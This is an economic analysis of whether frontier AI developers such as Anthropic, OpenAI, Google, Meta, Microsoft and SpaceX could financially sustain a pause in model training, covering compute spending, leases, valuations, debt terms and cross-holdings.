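Meta could probably still drop a good deal of its planned spending. It expected capital expenditure of $135bn to $145bn for 2026, and by late October most of that was spent or on order. But it was still working out its 2027 budget and capacity plans, so a pause announced then could have reduced that year's purchases before Meta committed to them.

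Alphabet has committed to more spending in advance, at $1.08tn. That equals more than five years of capital expenditure at the third quarter's rate, although the total may include things other than data centres. Microsoft is a supplier to Anthropic as well as a developer, so Anthropic is already obliged to pay for some of the capacity Microsoft is building.

None of these companies would cancel everything it could, because cloud customers and advertising would still need data centres during a pause in frontier training. A pause would therefore save only the future spending meant for training, which is much smaller than $51.4bn or $34.9bn a quarter.

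### How much computing goes into training?

Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38bn of it, or 27%, and free access to Claude took at most $0.64bn. Tom's Hardware estimates that the remaining $5.93bn or more, about 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44% of a much smaller total.

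A pause in training would free less than 66% of the computing. Anthropic's engineers write most of their code with Claude and would presumably continue. Safety research also needs chips, and a developer that paused out of caution might want to give it more. Anthropic does not publish how it divides the $5.93bn between these uses and training new models.

The bill has also grown since. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives about $18.8bn for the first nine months, which implies $9.9bn in the third quarter. If two-thirds of the third-quarter bill still went to training, research and internal use, a six-month halt would free at most about $13bn worth of chips. Anthropic would have to pay for most of them anyway, so how much the pause helped its accounts would depend on finding other uses for them.

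### What could a developer do with the idle chips?

The obvious choice for Anthropic is to use its training capacity to serve more customers. It could switch much of that capacity over without new equipment, because it runs all its computing as a single pool and has its own software to spread jobs across four families of chips. It says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had.

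Serving more customers would have good margins at first, since Anthropic spends only about 15 cents of each dollar of sales on serving them. The next customer would probably bring in less than the average one, but even $2 of sales per dollar of computing would comfortably cover the rent on that computing.

It is less clear how many customers are still waiting. Computing costs rose from 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, which suggests that new chips arrived faster than new sales. A paused developer might use extra capacity to remove usage limits. That would help keep customers on an ageing model for a while, but probably not for years.

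A developer could instead sublet its chips if its contracts allow it. Nvidia chips are the easiest to rent out because so many companies have software for them. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, are riskier to lease again because fewer customers can use them. Google and Broadcom account for about 42% of the $657bn in Anthropic's eight named contracts, so much of its capacity could be hard to sublet.

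Google has an easier task because it already uses its own chips for search, advertising and Gemini, and rents them to outsiders through its cloud business. Meta said in October that its capacity let it move resources between model training, its core business and new products. It could use freed chips to improve the models that choose advertisements and videos, although nobody knows how many it could use profitably. If Meta already had enough chips for advertising, thousands more might add little.

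How much the chips would earn also depends on what rivals do. If one developer paused alone, its rivals would probably be the most eager to rent its chips, and renting to them would help them train the models that the pause was meant to delay. If everyone paused together, many chips would come onto the market at once and rents would fall. The developer would then lose fewer customers but earn less from its spare capacity.

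### A six-month halt with owned and rented chips

Suppose three developers use identical equipment for training. One bought it for $60bn and pays $0.1bn a month for electricity and upkeep. The other two each rent it for $1.2bn a month, electricity included. One renter has to pay until the contract ends, while the other can leave on 90 days' notice. Each developer also planned to add $6bn of equipment after three months but has not yet signed anything. The renters would each have paid $0.12bn a month to rent it.

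All three stop training for six months and switch the chips off. The renter that can give notice does so on the first day.

| Spending avoided, $bn | Owned | Rented, no exit | Rented, 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and upkeep | 0.6 | in the rent | in the rent |
| Rent on existing chips | – | 0 | 3.6 |
| New equipment | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **6.6** | **0.4** | **4.0** |
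| Chips left for restarting | all | all | none |

The owner saves the most cash because it would have paid for the new equipment all at once, but most of that saving is only delayed spending. If it buys the equipment when the pause ends, its lasting saving is about $0.6bn. The renter that gave notice keeps its $3.6bn saving, but it has to find new chips before it can train again, perhaps at a higher price.

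None of them should switch the chips off if they can find other users. At the market rent of $1.2bn a month, the equipment could earn up to $7.2bn over the six months, more than any of the three would save. By keeping the chips running, the owner would give up its $0.6bn saving on electricity and upkeep. Even if the chips were in use only half the time, they would bring in around $3.6bn.

Anthropic mostly rents under contracts it cannot end early. The main exception is its contract with SpaceX, which it can end by giving notice, but no notice can take effect before spring 2027.

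### Is rented capacity more flexible?

Renting chips gives a developer flexibility if its contracts are short. It can hand the chips back, and somebody else bears the loss as they become outdated.

Anthropic rents on quite different terms. SpaceX accounts for only about 18% of the value of Anthropic's eight named contracts. Short-term computing is available, but Anthropic says it usually costs more per unit, as one would expect when the supplier takes the risk of having to find another customer. The notice clause also lets SpaceX leave, so Anthropic could lose that capacity at a bad moment even if it never paused.

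Anthropic has begun to secure the building and the power first and commit to the chips later, so during a pause it could leave the building unfilled and avoid most of the cost. But some of the power and building agreements last 20 years, compared with five for the chip leases. Payments under those 20-year agreements rise every year, and suppliers can pass on fuel costs without a cap. A pause in the middle of the decade would leave Anthropic paying for gas generators that it might not need until much later.

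For a halt of a few months, owning chips seems at least as flexible as renting them on Anthropic's terms. Google and Meta can decide how to use their chips, and they owe no rent on the ones they have bought. Over several years, renting could be more flexible, because leases eventually expire, while owned chips lose value whether or not the owner trains on them. Most of Anthropic's leases and cloud contracts, however, don't run out until the early 2030s.

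### Staff

Staff cost much less than computing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. Assuming each cost $1m a year in cash, the payroll would be about $440m a month, compared with $3.3bn a month for computing in the third quarter.

A developer would be unlikely to save much on staff during a pause. It would need its researchers again when training resumed, and in a unilateral pause its rivals would be glad to hire them. It could move some of them to safety research or to making existing models cheaper to run. Companies can also shrink their payrolls without a pause. Meta cut its workforce by 15%, to 66,775, in the year to September 2026 while continuing its frontier work.

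## Could a company that paused still raise money?

A standalone lab that paused could probably still raise money, but it would get a lower price for its shares just when it needed the cash. Alphabet and Meta also raise outside money, but they could do without it if they built fewer data centres.

### Why a lab's price depends on growth

OpenAI's latest investors valued it at $1.25tn, or 25 times its run rate of $50bn. Anthropic's offering price came to about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect far higher sales in a few years, and one can work back from those sales to a price:

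```
price today = revenue in year 4 × value per dollar of revenue
              ÷ (1 + required return)^4
```

Suppose a lab has a revenue run rate of $50bn, which investors expect to grow by 60% a year. They think the lab will be worth six times its revenue in year 4, and they want a return of 13% a year.

| | Revenue in year 4, $bn | Price today, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, 60% growth each year | 328 | 1,206 |
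| One flat year, then 60% growth | 205 | 754 |
| One flat year, then 50% growth | 169 | 621 |

In the second row, the lab keeps every customer and loses only a year's growth, but its price still falls by three-eighths. The drop comes on the day investors hear of the pause, long before most of the lost sales would have come in. It would be smaller for a slower-growing company, about a sixth at 20% annual growth.

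Investors revised Anthropic's price about as sharply in autumn 2026, without any long halt. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers put its fair value at up to $2tn in early October. They lowered this to between $1.4tn and $1.5tn after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, and the valuations under discussion fell to $1.2tn or $1.3tn. The growth figures probably don't explain all of the first drop. According to thezvi, prediction markets marked Anthropic down only about 4% on the third-quarter revenue, because traders already knew that it had had a difficult period.

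### Selling shares at half the price

At a lower valuation, a lab has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount of cash. The new investors' share is the new money divided by the company's value including that money. Here, a lab raises $50bn at a valuation of either $1.2tn or $600bn before the new money.

| | At $1.2tn | At $600bn |
|---|---|---|
| Value including the new money, $bn | 1,250 | 650 |
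| New investors' share | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| What remains of an earlier 10% stake | 9.6% | 9.2% |

The extra dilution is modest, and it costs the old shareholders nothing if $600bn is a fair price. Their stake lost half its value when the lab's prospects worsened, before the lab sold the new shares. Dilution hurts them only if the shares are sold for too little. If the company proved to be worth $1.25tn, the new investors' 7.7% would be worth $96bn, which is $46bn more than they paid, and the old shareholders would bear that loss. Only that $46bn should be counted as the cost of more expensive finance during a pause.

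A lab that needs $50bn only once can accept the lower valuation, but the dilution adds up if it needs that much every year. After three such rounds at $600bn, the original shareholders would hold 79% of the company, compared with 88% at $1.2tn. Labs also pay their staff partly in shares, and at half the share price they would have to give out twice as many or make up the difference in cash.

Investors in private companies often have a right to extra shares if the company later raises money at a lower valuation. OpenAI's investors bought in at a valuation of $852bn in March 2026. OpenAI has not published their terms, but if they have this right, a round at $600bn could trigger it and dilute other shareholders further, on top of the dilution from the round itself. These rights usually end when a company lists, which is one advantage Anthropic now has.

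### Dearer debt, and less of it

Lenders care about the share price, because a company can sell shares to repay them, and about the credit rating. Anthropic's rating is BB+, one notch below investment grade, so its debt counts as "junk". *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), which describes documents that the Financial Times obtained, reports that KBRA, a smaller agency, assigned the rating in June 2026 without figures for free cash flow. *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that bond-fund managers expect the three big agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, to choose the BB range too.

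Anthropic has so far borrowed cheaply with Broadcom's backing. In a $35bn deal in 2026, a separate company borrowed the money to buy chips, which it rents to Anthropic. Broadcom backed most of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the senior part but wanted about 8.5% on roughly $4.4bn that depended on Anthropic's own credit. Junior debt from Anthropic's deals has since traded at yields above 10%.

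A second deal, worth $63bn, followed in October. Broadcom promised to cover any fall in the chips' value, up to the full amount of the senior loans (The Business Times, *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*, 2026). If Anthropic had to borrow all $63bn on its own credit, at 8.5% instead of 5.75%, it would pay another $1.7bn a year in interest. Broadcom might be less willing to guarantee a third deal for a lab that had stopped training.

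Anthropic could afford an extra $1.7bn, but it would have more trouble finding enough lenders, because many pension funds and insurers may not buy junk bonds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the high-grade corporate bond market at $8.6tn and the American junk market at about $1.7tn. Anthropic's commitments to 2030 are roughly $450bn, more than a quarter of that junk market. It therefore needs growing sales, more money from shareholders or a better rating, and a long unilateral pause would make all of these harder to get.

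### Which loan terms could a pause trigger?

Loan agreements commonly require a borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, or to keep its debt below some multiple of its earnings. A borrower that breaches either requirement may have to repay the loan early. Its other lenders often then gain the right to demand early repayment too, so even a small breach can force the company to repay a large amount of debt early.

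Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Anthropic's main bank loan is a five-year, $15bn credit line. The Business Times reports no term that would make a pause in itself a breach. The interest margin runs from 0.75 percentage points with an A rating to 1.25 points at the bottom of investment grade, a difference of only $75m a year if the line is fully drawn. The banks also hold guarantees and claims on assets, which they will release once two of the three big credit rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. If a pause delayed those ratings, the banks would remain first in line to be repaid, and Anthropic would have less security to offer other lenders.

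Some of Anthropic's other funding depends on sales. If it had issued all $42bn of its Broadcom notes, missing their revenue conditions would add about $1.7bn a year in interest. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Amazon invested $5bn immediately and made up to $20bn more conditional on commercial milestones. Anthropic can also borrow $77bn from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through notes that convert into Anthropic shares, though this total probably includes the Broadcom notes. That would be a large reserve for a paused lab if it still met the conditions when it asked for the money.

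A company that has issued convertible notes may also have to repay them in cash if its share price falls. Holders take shares when the price is high, but if it drops below the conversion price, they do better to wait for repayment.

These terms depend on a lab's revenue, so losing its customers could trigger all of them even if the lab kept training. A short pause might not trigger any of them if customers kept paying.

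### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering on record. The company and some of its investors sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81bn. Seven technology companies bought another $26bn of shares in a private sale at the same price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's own proceeds from both sales at about $104.8bn after fees.

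Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10bn each in the private sale, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought the rest. All seven make chips or run cloud services, so many of them stand to gain when Anthropic expands. A pause would take away part of their reason to invest again. Google would lose as a shareholder and supplier but gain as a competitor.

The share price has swung widely since then. Trading opened at $111.50, and the shares closed that day at $97.17. The following Tuesday they closed at $81.90, below the offer price, but by early December they were 45% above it, at about $120. To raise $50bn, Anthropic would have had to issue about 610 million shares at $81.90 and 415 million at the December price. A lab that paused with little cash would have to accept whatever price it could get, while one with plenty could wait for a higher price.

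### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI raised $122bn in March 2026 at a valuation of $852bn, including the new money. Three companies had committed $110bn of this by February, with $50bn from Amazon and $30bn each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If any one of them had withdrawn because of a pause, OpenAI would have lost at least $30bn, about a quarter of the round.

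SoftBank might have little choice but to keep funding OpenAI during a pause. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) reports that SoftBank expected to have put about $65bn into OpenAI by October, and that SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day in June on news that OpenAI's listing might be delayed. But a pause could weaken SoftBank just when OpenAI wanted more money from it.

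OpenAI found it harder to raise money in the autumn round. It first sought at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn. *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) reports that some investors resisted that price, some had tired of funding AI companies, and others wanted to see what Anthropic's shares would fetch. OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25tn and then cut its fundraising target to between $15bn and $20bn. It had $11bn by 6 November and $15bn by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

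OpenAI was promising growth while it raised this money. One of Reuters' sources said that the company had projected a run rate of $70bn by the end of 2026, which would make $1.25tn about 18 times revenue rather than 25. At the end of November the run rate was still $50bn, and investors told the Wall Street Journal that they had grown more worried. A lab in an open-ended pause would have to raise money without any such projection.

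OpenAI has also put off its listing to 2027. In June, people involved in the discussions told the New York Times that the main reason was Sam Altman's insistence on a $1tn valuation. In September, Altman said that listing now would be "ill-advised" because the company needed more time for safety. Both accounts may be true, but the first makes it harder to treat the delay as a sacrifice for safety. Until then, OpenAI has to raise money from technology companies, state investment funds and mutual funds. In Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, venture capitalist Sarah Kunst said that the stock market has far more money than private investors do.

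Suppliers also raise part of the money. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, announced in November that it was raising about $10bn in shares and $10bn in debt. It then declared its OpenAI contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. This protects OpenAI from a sudden stop in funding for that contract. Oracle's investors would want to know whether OpenAI was still training before they funded another one.

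### Alphabet and Meta raise money too

Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1bn in the third quarter of 2026, its second negative quarter in a row. It raised about $41bn from shares and bonds that quarter, after selling $49.6bn of shares and $20.3bn of bonds in the previous one, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Alphabet therefore raised about $111bn in six months, more than Anthropic received from its listing and private sale together. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027 (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

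Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1bn in the same quarter, down from $10.6bn a year earlier. The company created a class of non-voting shares, which lets it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown.

Alphabet and Meta spent more cash than their businesses brought in because they were building so much. Alphabet could have closed its gap by cutting that quarter's capital expenditure by 18%, and Meta by cutting 6%, without dismissing anyone or shutting down a service. They could not cancel orders overnight, but within a few quarters they could cover their spending with what their businesses bring in. A standalone lab that stops expanding still owes rent on the chips it has already reserved, and its income may no longer cover it.

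A pause would probably lower Alphabet's share price as well, but Alphabet would have much less need to sell shares. It can also repay lenders from its advertising income. Bond investors have complained about Anthropic's lack of other businesses, according to NDTV Profit.

Meta has less financial leeway than its small shortfall suggests. A judge in New Mexico has ordered it to pay $25bn in a privacy case, and it plans to appeal. If it loses the appeal, it might have to borrow even during a pause, although its third-quarter operating income was $22.9bn before legal charges.

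### Would investors reward a halt that avoided a disaster?

A pause might protect shareholders' money. If a lab's next model would cause a catastrophe, followed by lawsuits, bans and lost customers, pausing would leave the lab worth more. On this view, its share price could rise when it announced the pause.

Suppose a pause would cost a $1.2tn lab a tenth of its value, or $120bn, and a disaster would destroy 60%, or $720bn. The pause would then benefit shareholders only if it lowered the probability of disaster by at least 17 percentage points, and an investor who thought disaster was that likely would be unlikely to own the shares.

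A company that pauses alone also remains exposed to danger from its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic's shareholders could therefore bear the cost of a pause and still lose money after a rival's safety incident.

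The case is better for diversified investors. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were together worth about $12.5tn in November 2026, based on figures in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. If a fund held the same percentage stake in each of them and in the lab, and the disaster also cut the three companies' value by a tenth, the total loss would be nearly $2tn. The pause would then pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 6 percentage points. But such a fund would gain most from a joint pause and would have little reason to reward one lab for stopping alone.

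Lenders might also favour caution. They receive the same interest however good the next model is, and they lose heavily if the company collapses. But they want the company to earn enough to pay that interest, so they would probably prefer a short pause to a long one.

Investors have tolerated talk of slowing down. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially for its listing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's peers worldwide agreed. Investors valued Anthropic at $965bn then and at about $1.5tn in November. But Anthropic never asked them to fund a long unilateral pause, and thezvi reads its prospectus as ruling one out.

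The investors who bought in November were not looking for caution either. They paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed, even though nearly a third of the prospectus describes risks. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

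Investors also see little from a successful pause except the lost sales. They would be most likely to reward a pause after a serious accident at the lab itself, when customers were already leaving and regulators were about to act. The lab's share price might still fall, but by less than if the lab had not paused.

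## Where do Microsoft, Amazon and xAI fit?

Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all earn money from other companies' AI models, so a pause at a developer they don't control could still cost them income. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gets most of its AI revenue by renting chips to xAI's rivals. Microsoft gets about a ninth of its revenue from OpenAI. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic, resell its models and own part of it.

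### Could SpaceX carry xAI through a pause?

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, in a deal that Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) valued at $1.25tn, and listed its shares in June. It divides its business into AI, connectivity (mostly Starlink satellite internet) and space launches. The table shows its results for the third quarter of 2026 in billions of dollars. Revenue comes from Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*, operating results from 24 Kanal's *SpaceX Ілона Маска наростила виторг на 161% за рік*, and capital expenditure from Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

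| | Revenue | Operating profit | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.56 | 0.43 | 16.4 |
| Connectivity | 5.25 | 2.4 | 3.2, with space |
| Space | 1.77 | −0.01 | – |
| **Total** | **14.58** | **2.8** | **19.6** |

SpaceX's AI division includes the social network X, the chatbot Grok and Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX bought in 2026. Most of the division's revenue came from renting computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, another developer, so X, Grok and Cursor brought in less than $3.8bn in total, or at most about a quarter of SpaceX's revenue. Sriram writes that rivals have so far overshadowed Grok, so xAI also has fewer customers to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI.

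SpaceX could pay for xAI during a pause as long as its tenants kept paying rent. Its free cash flow was −$10.0bn in the third quarter, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. Adding back the $19.6bn of capital expenditure gives operating cash flow of about $9.6bn. Without capital expenditure on its AI division, SpaceX's free cash flow would have been $6.4bn.

Without the rent, SpaceX might have little money to spare. Starlink, which has 13.6 million subscribers, doubled its operating profit in a year to $2.4bn, enough to pay for a research staff the size of Anthropic's. But SpaceX also spent $3.2bn on satellites, rockets and other equipment outside AI. Starlink's average monthly revenue per subscriber has also fallen, from $99 in 2023 to $69, as it expands into poorer countries.

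A pause at xAI probably wouldn't end SpaceX's need for outside money either, because SpaceX is building data centres for its tenants as well as for itself. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and plans to add 10 gigawatts in 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates a cost of $30bn to $50bn per gigawatt, which would put the 2027 expansion at $300bn to $500bn. SpaceX forecasts capital expenditure of $35bn to $40bn for the fourth quarter of 2026, although Sriram reports that it expects spending to stay near the third quarter's level. Hargreaves Lansdown thinks SpaceX will have to raise more cash by spring 2027.

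### What the rent adds

If xAI paused alone, SpaceX could rent its training chips to other developers. Rents were still rising in October 2026, so the extra income might exceed what xAI lost on Grok. The pause would then cost SpaceX little in the short run, but SpaceX would give up its chance of catching the leading developers, which is presumably why it trains models.

A pause at Anthropic could hurt SpaceX more. At the original $1.25bn a month, Anthropic would have paid $3.75bn in the third quarter, about half of the AI division's revenue. At the full $3.1bn a month, it would pay $9.3bn a quarter, or 25% to 28% of the $33bn to $37bn in total revenue that SpaceX expects in the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic can give 90 days' notice from early that year.

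SpaceX could probably find another tenant if Anthropic left while other developers were still short of chips. In a joint pause, several tenants might leave at once, with few developers to replace them. A joint pause could therefore cost SpaceX more than a pause by xAI alone, whereas it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI less than pausing alone.

### How much does Microsoft get from OpenAI?

Microsoft's filing for the third quarter of 2026 shows $10bn of revenue from OpenAI, about 11% of its total. This was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). In the year to June 2026, OpenAI accounted for $24.1bn, or about 7%, of Microsoft's revenue.

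The $10bn Microsoft received from OpenAI combines payments for cloud services with a share of OpenAI's sales. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), OpenAI reportedly hands over 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. The payments are capped and run until 2030. On OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10bn, the share would be about $2bn. The remaining $8bn or so for cloud services would be nearly a quarter of Microsoft's $33.2bn in Azure cloud revenue.

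OpenAI thus owed Microsoft about as much for the quarter as it received from all its own customers. It could pay only because investors had given it money. If a pause made those investors hesitate, Microsoft's income from OpenAI would be at risk even if OpenAI's customers stayed. OpenAI had not yet paid all of the $10bn. Its unpaid balance with Microsoft was $7.2bn at the end of September, up from $6.0bn in June.

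Microsoft seems to earn much less from the rest of its AI business than from OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) covers an outside analysis that attributes around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. If that is right, Microsoft's AI revenue was about $34bn in the year to June, a tenth of its total revenue.

### OpenAI's share of the backlog

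Microsoft's backlog is the value of services that business customers have contracted for but not yet received. It stood at $677bn at the end of September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Microsoft last gave OpenAI's share in January, when it was 45% of $625bn, or about $281bn, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

The share has probably fallen since then, and one can work out a minimum for June. The backlog was $368bn in June 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. On its earnings call in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that the backlog had reached $678bn and had grown by 25% without OpenAI. Even if none of the $368bn was OpenAI's, other customers' orders could have grown to no more than $460bn:

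```
other customers, June 2026:  at most 368 × 1.25 = 460
OpenAI, June 2026:           at least 678 − 460 = 218
OpenAI's share:              at least 218 ÷ 678 = 32%
```

If OpenAI's orders in June were no larger than those in January's figures, its share was at most 41%. Either way, Microsoft was counting on at least $218bn from a company with a run rate of about $50bn.

OpenAI would need nearly seven years to use up $218bn of services at $8bn a quarter. Microsoft's whole backlog has an average duration of only 2.3 years, so OpenAI's contracts probably require much larger payments later. A pause that kept OpenAI's revenue flat would make those payments harder to meet.

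### What would a pause at OpenAI do to Microsoft?

Microsoft would have a weaker product to sell for a while, but it could offer customers other developers' models. Its cloud already carries models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and the number of customers building with more than one provider's models grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. Microsoft also designs its Copilot assistants so that it can swap models. A company paying for Copilot might not care whose model it used if the answers kept improving.

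Microsoft would lose more if OpenAI stopped paying for capacity. It could probably rent some of that capacity to others, since demand for Azure exceeded supply in July. But customers waiting for a few thousand chips may not want everything OpenAI reserved, especially if Microsoft has to find customers for it all at once. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said it could also slow its purchases of chips, which have short lead times and make up most of its capital expenditure. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier developers.

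A pause would also lower the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which was 24% at the end of September. At a valuation of $1.25tn, that stake is worth about $300bn. Microsoft had invested $11.9bn by June, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*. If a year without growth cut OpenAI's price by three-eighths, as in the example of the lab growing at 60% a year, the stake would lose about $112bn. That is roughly nine months of Microsoft's profit, though Microsoft would lose no cash unless it had planned to sell.

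Microsoft could afford a pause better than most. Its free cash flow was $19.6bn in the second quarter of 2026, and it expected to stay positive in the year to June 2027, whereas Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

### What would a pause at Microsoft do to OpenAI?

OpenAI might benefit if Microsoft stopped training its own models. In January 2026, Microsoft said that it gave scarce chips first to its own products, then to its researchers and only then to Azure customers. If the training stopped, OpenAI and other customers could get some of the researchers' chips. Microsoft would probably also use more of OpenAI's models in its products.

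Microsoft's MAI models help it cut costs. By the company's own comparisons, MAI-Code-1-Flash does the most common Excel tasks about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at a much lower cost, though matching a frontier model on routine spreadsheet work is easier than matching it on everything. In a pause, Microsoft would keep the savings from models already in use, but it would have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for abilities its own models lacked.

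How long Microsoft could rely on OpenAI depends on its rights to OpenAI's technology. An agreement in October 2025 extended those rights to 2032, according to VectorShift. The two companies amended their deal in April 2026, allowing OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud. On an earnings call at the end of that month, Microsoft said it was still building on OpenAI's intellectual property, so it evidently kept at least some of its rights.

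Because of those rights, pausing alone would cost Microsoft little. It could stop all its frontier training and still sell frontier models, as long as OpenAI kept making them. The rights would be worth less in a joint pause, because OpenAI would have nothing new to share.

### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Google competes with Anthropic but also makes money from it as a supplier, reseller and shareholder. Amazon has the same three ties to Anthropic and has also agreed to invest in OpenAI.

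A pause by Google DeepMind or Anthropic would therefore help some parts of these companies and hurt others. The table shows the likely direction of each effect.

| | Google DeepMind pauses alone | Anthropic pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google's sales of Gemini | fall | rise |
| Google's and Amazon's fees for reselling Claude | rise | fall |
| Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon | continue | continue |
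| Value of Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic | rises | falls |
| Value of Amazon's shares in OpenAI | rises | rises |

### If Google DeepMind paused alone

Google would recover part of the lost income through Anthropic. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on Gemini through Google's cloud and switches to Claude on the same cloud. At the average rate Anthropic pays its cloud partners, Google would keep about $16. It might also earn something from the extra computing if Anthropic ran Claude on Google's chips and was already using its contracted minimum. If the customer went to OpenAI instead, Google would get no resale fee.

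Google could also rent DeepMind's idle chips to Anthropic, which would probably raise the value of its Anthropic shares. But Google would probably keep paying SpaceX for a while under a computing contract reportedly worth $30bn.

### If Anthropic paused alone

Google and Amazon would still receive their minimum payments, assuming Anthropic could afford them. Their resale fees would fall, but probably not by much. If Anthropic lost $5.1bn, or 30% of its third-quarter revenue, and half of that had come through cloud providers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would together lose about $0.4bn in fees.

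If customers moved a third of the $5.1bn to Gemini, Google would gain $1.7bn of sales in a quarter, more than four times the fees that all three cloud companies had lost. Even after the cost of serving those customers, Google's AI business would almost certainly be better off. Amazon's gain would be less direct. Customers who moved to OpenAI could increase the value of Amazon's OpenAI shares, and OpenAI might buy some of its additional computing from Amazon's cloud.

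On paper, Google's losses could easily exceed its gains. If Anthropic's share price fell by three-eighths from the November offering, the $10bn of shares that Google bought then would lose $3.75bn, before counting its older shares. The same fall from a valuation of $1.5tn would take about $5.6bn off every 1% of Anthropic that Google or Amazon owned. If a pause made Anthropic miss its commercial milestones, Amazon would at least keep the further $20bn it had promised Anthropic.

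Alphabet's accounts show how large these swings can be. It recorded a $99.0bn gain on its equity holdings in the second quarter of 2026, almost four times its profit for the third quarter. In the third quarter its other income and expenses were −$8.2bn, which TheWrap attributes to a fall in the price of its SpaceX shares. If Anthropic paused and stopped renting from SpaceX, Alphabet could therefore lose money on its shares in both companies.

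None of this is cash until Alphabet sells the shares. In the quarter when it recorded the $99.0bn gain, it still raised about $70bn from investors to help pay for data centres and other spending. During a pause at DeepMind, Alphabet could raise money by selling some of its Anthropic shares, whose price would probably be rising. During a pause at Anthropic, it would get a worse price, and a large sale could push the price down further just when Anthropic needed to sell shares itself.

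### Mistral and customers who run models themselves

Mistral, a French developer, can sell to customers who care as much about controlling the model as about its quality. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would offer Mistral's models in a version of its cloud that customers can run on their own equipment, even without an outside connection. A government office that uses a model this way has to install each new version itself, so it might not notice a missing upgrade for months.

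Selling through Microsoft also puts Mistral's models beside those of its competitors. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 11,000 models, so customers who don't need a disconnected system could easily switch to another if Mistral paused alone.

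## Would a company that can afford to halt choose to?

A company that can afford to halt still has little reason to do so alone. If its rivals continue, a diversified company can lose as much profit by stopping as a standalone lab does. A joint pause should appeal to it more, because that would protect its older businesses. Google's published policy, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, leaves it room to continue if its competitors do.

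### An invention that eats into old profits

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a company in a competitive market does. The competitive company earns hardly any profit beforehand, so nearly all the profit from the invention is new. The monopolist already earns a profit, and the invention replaces part of it. Arrow was writing about inventions that lower the cost of producing an existing product, but the argument also applies to a new product that takes customers from an old one.

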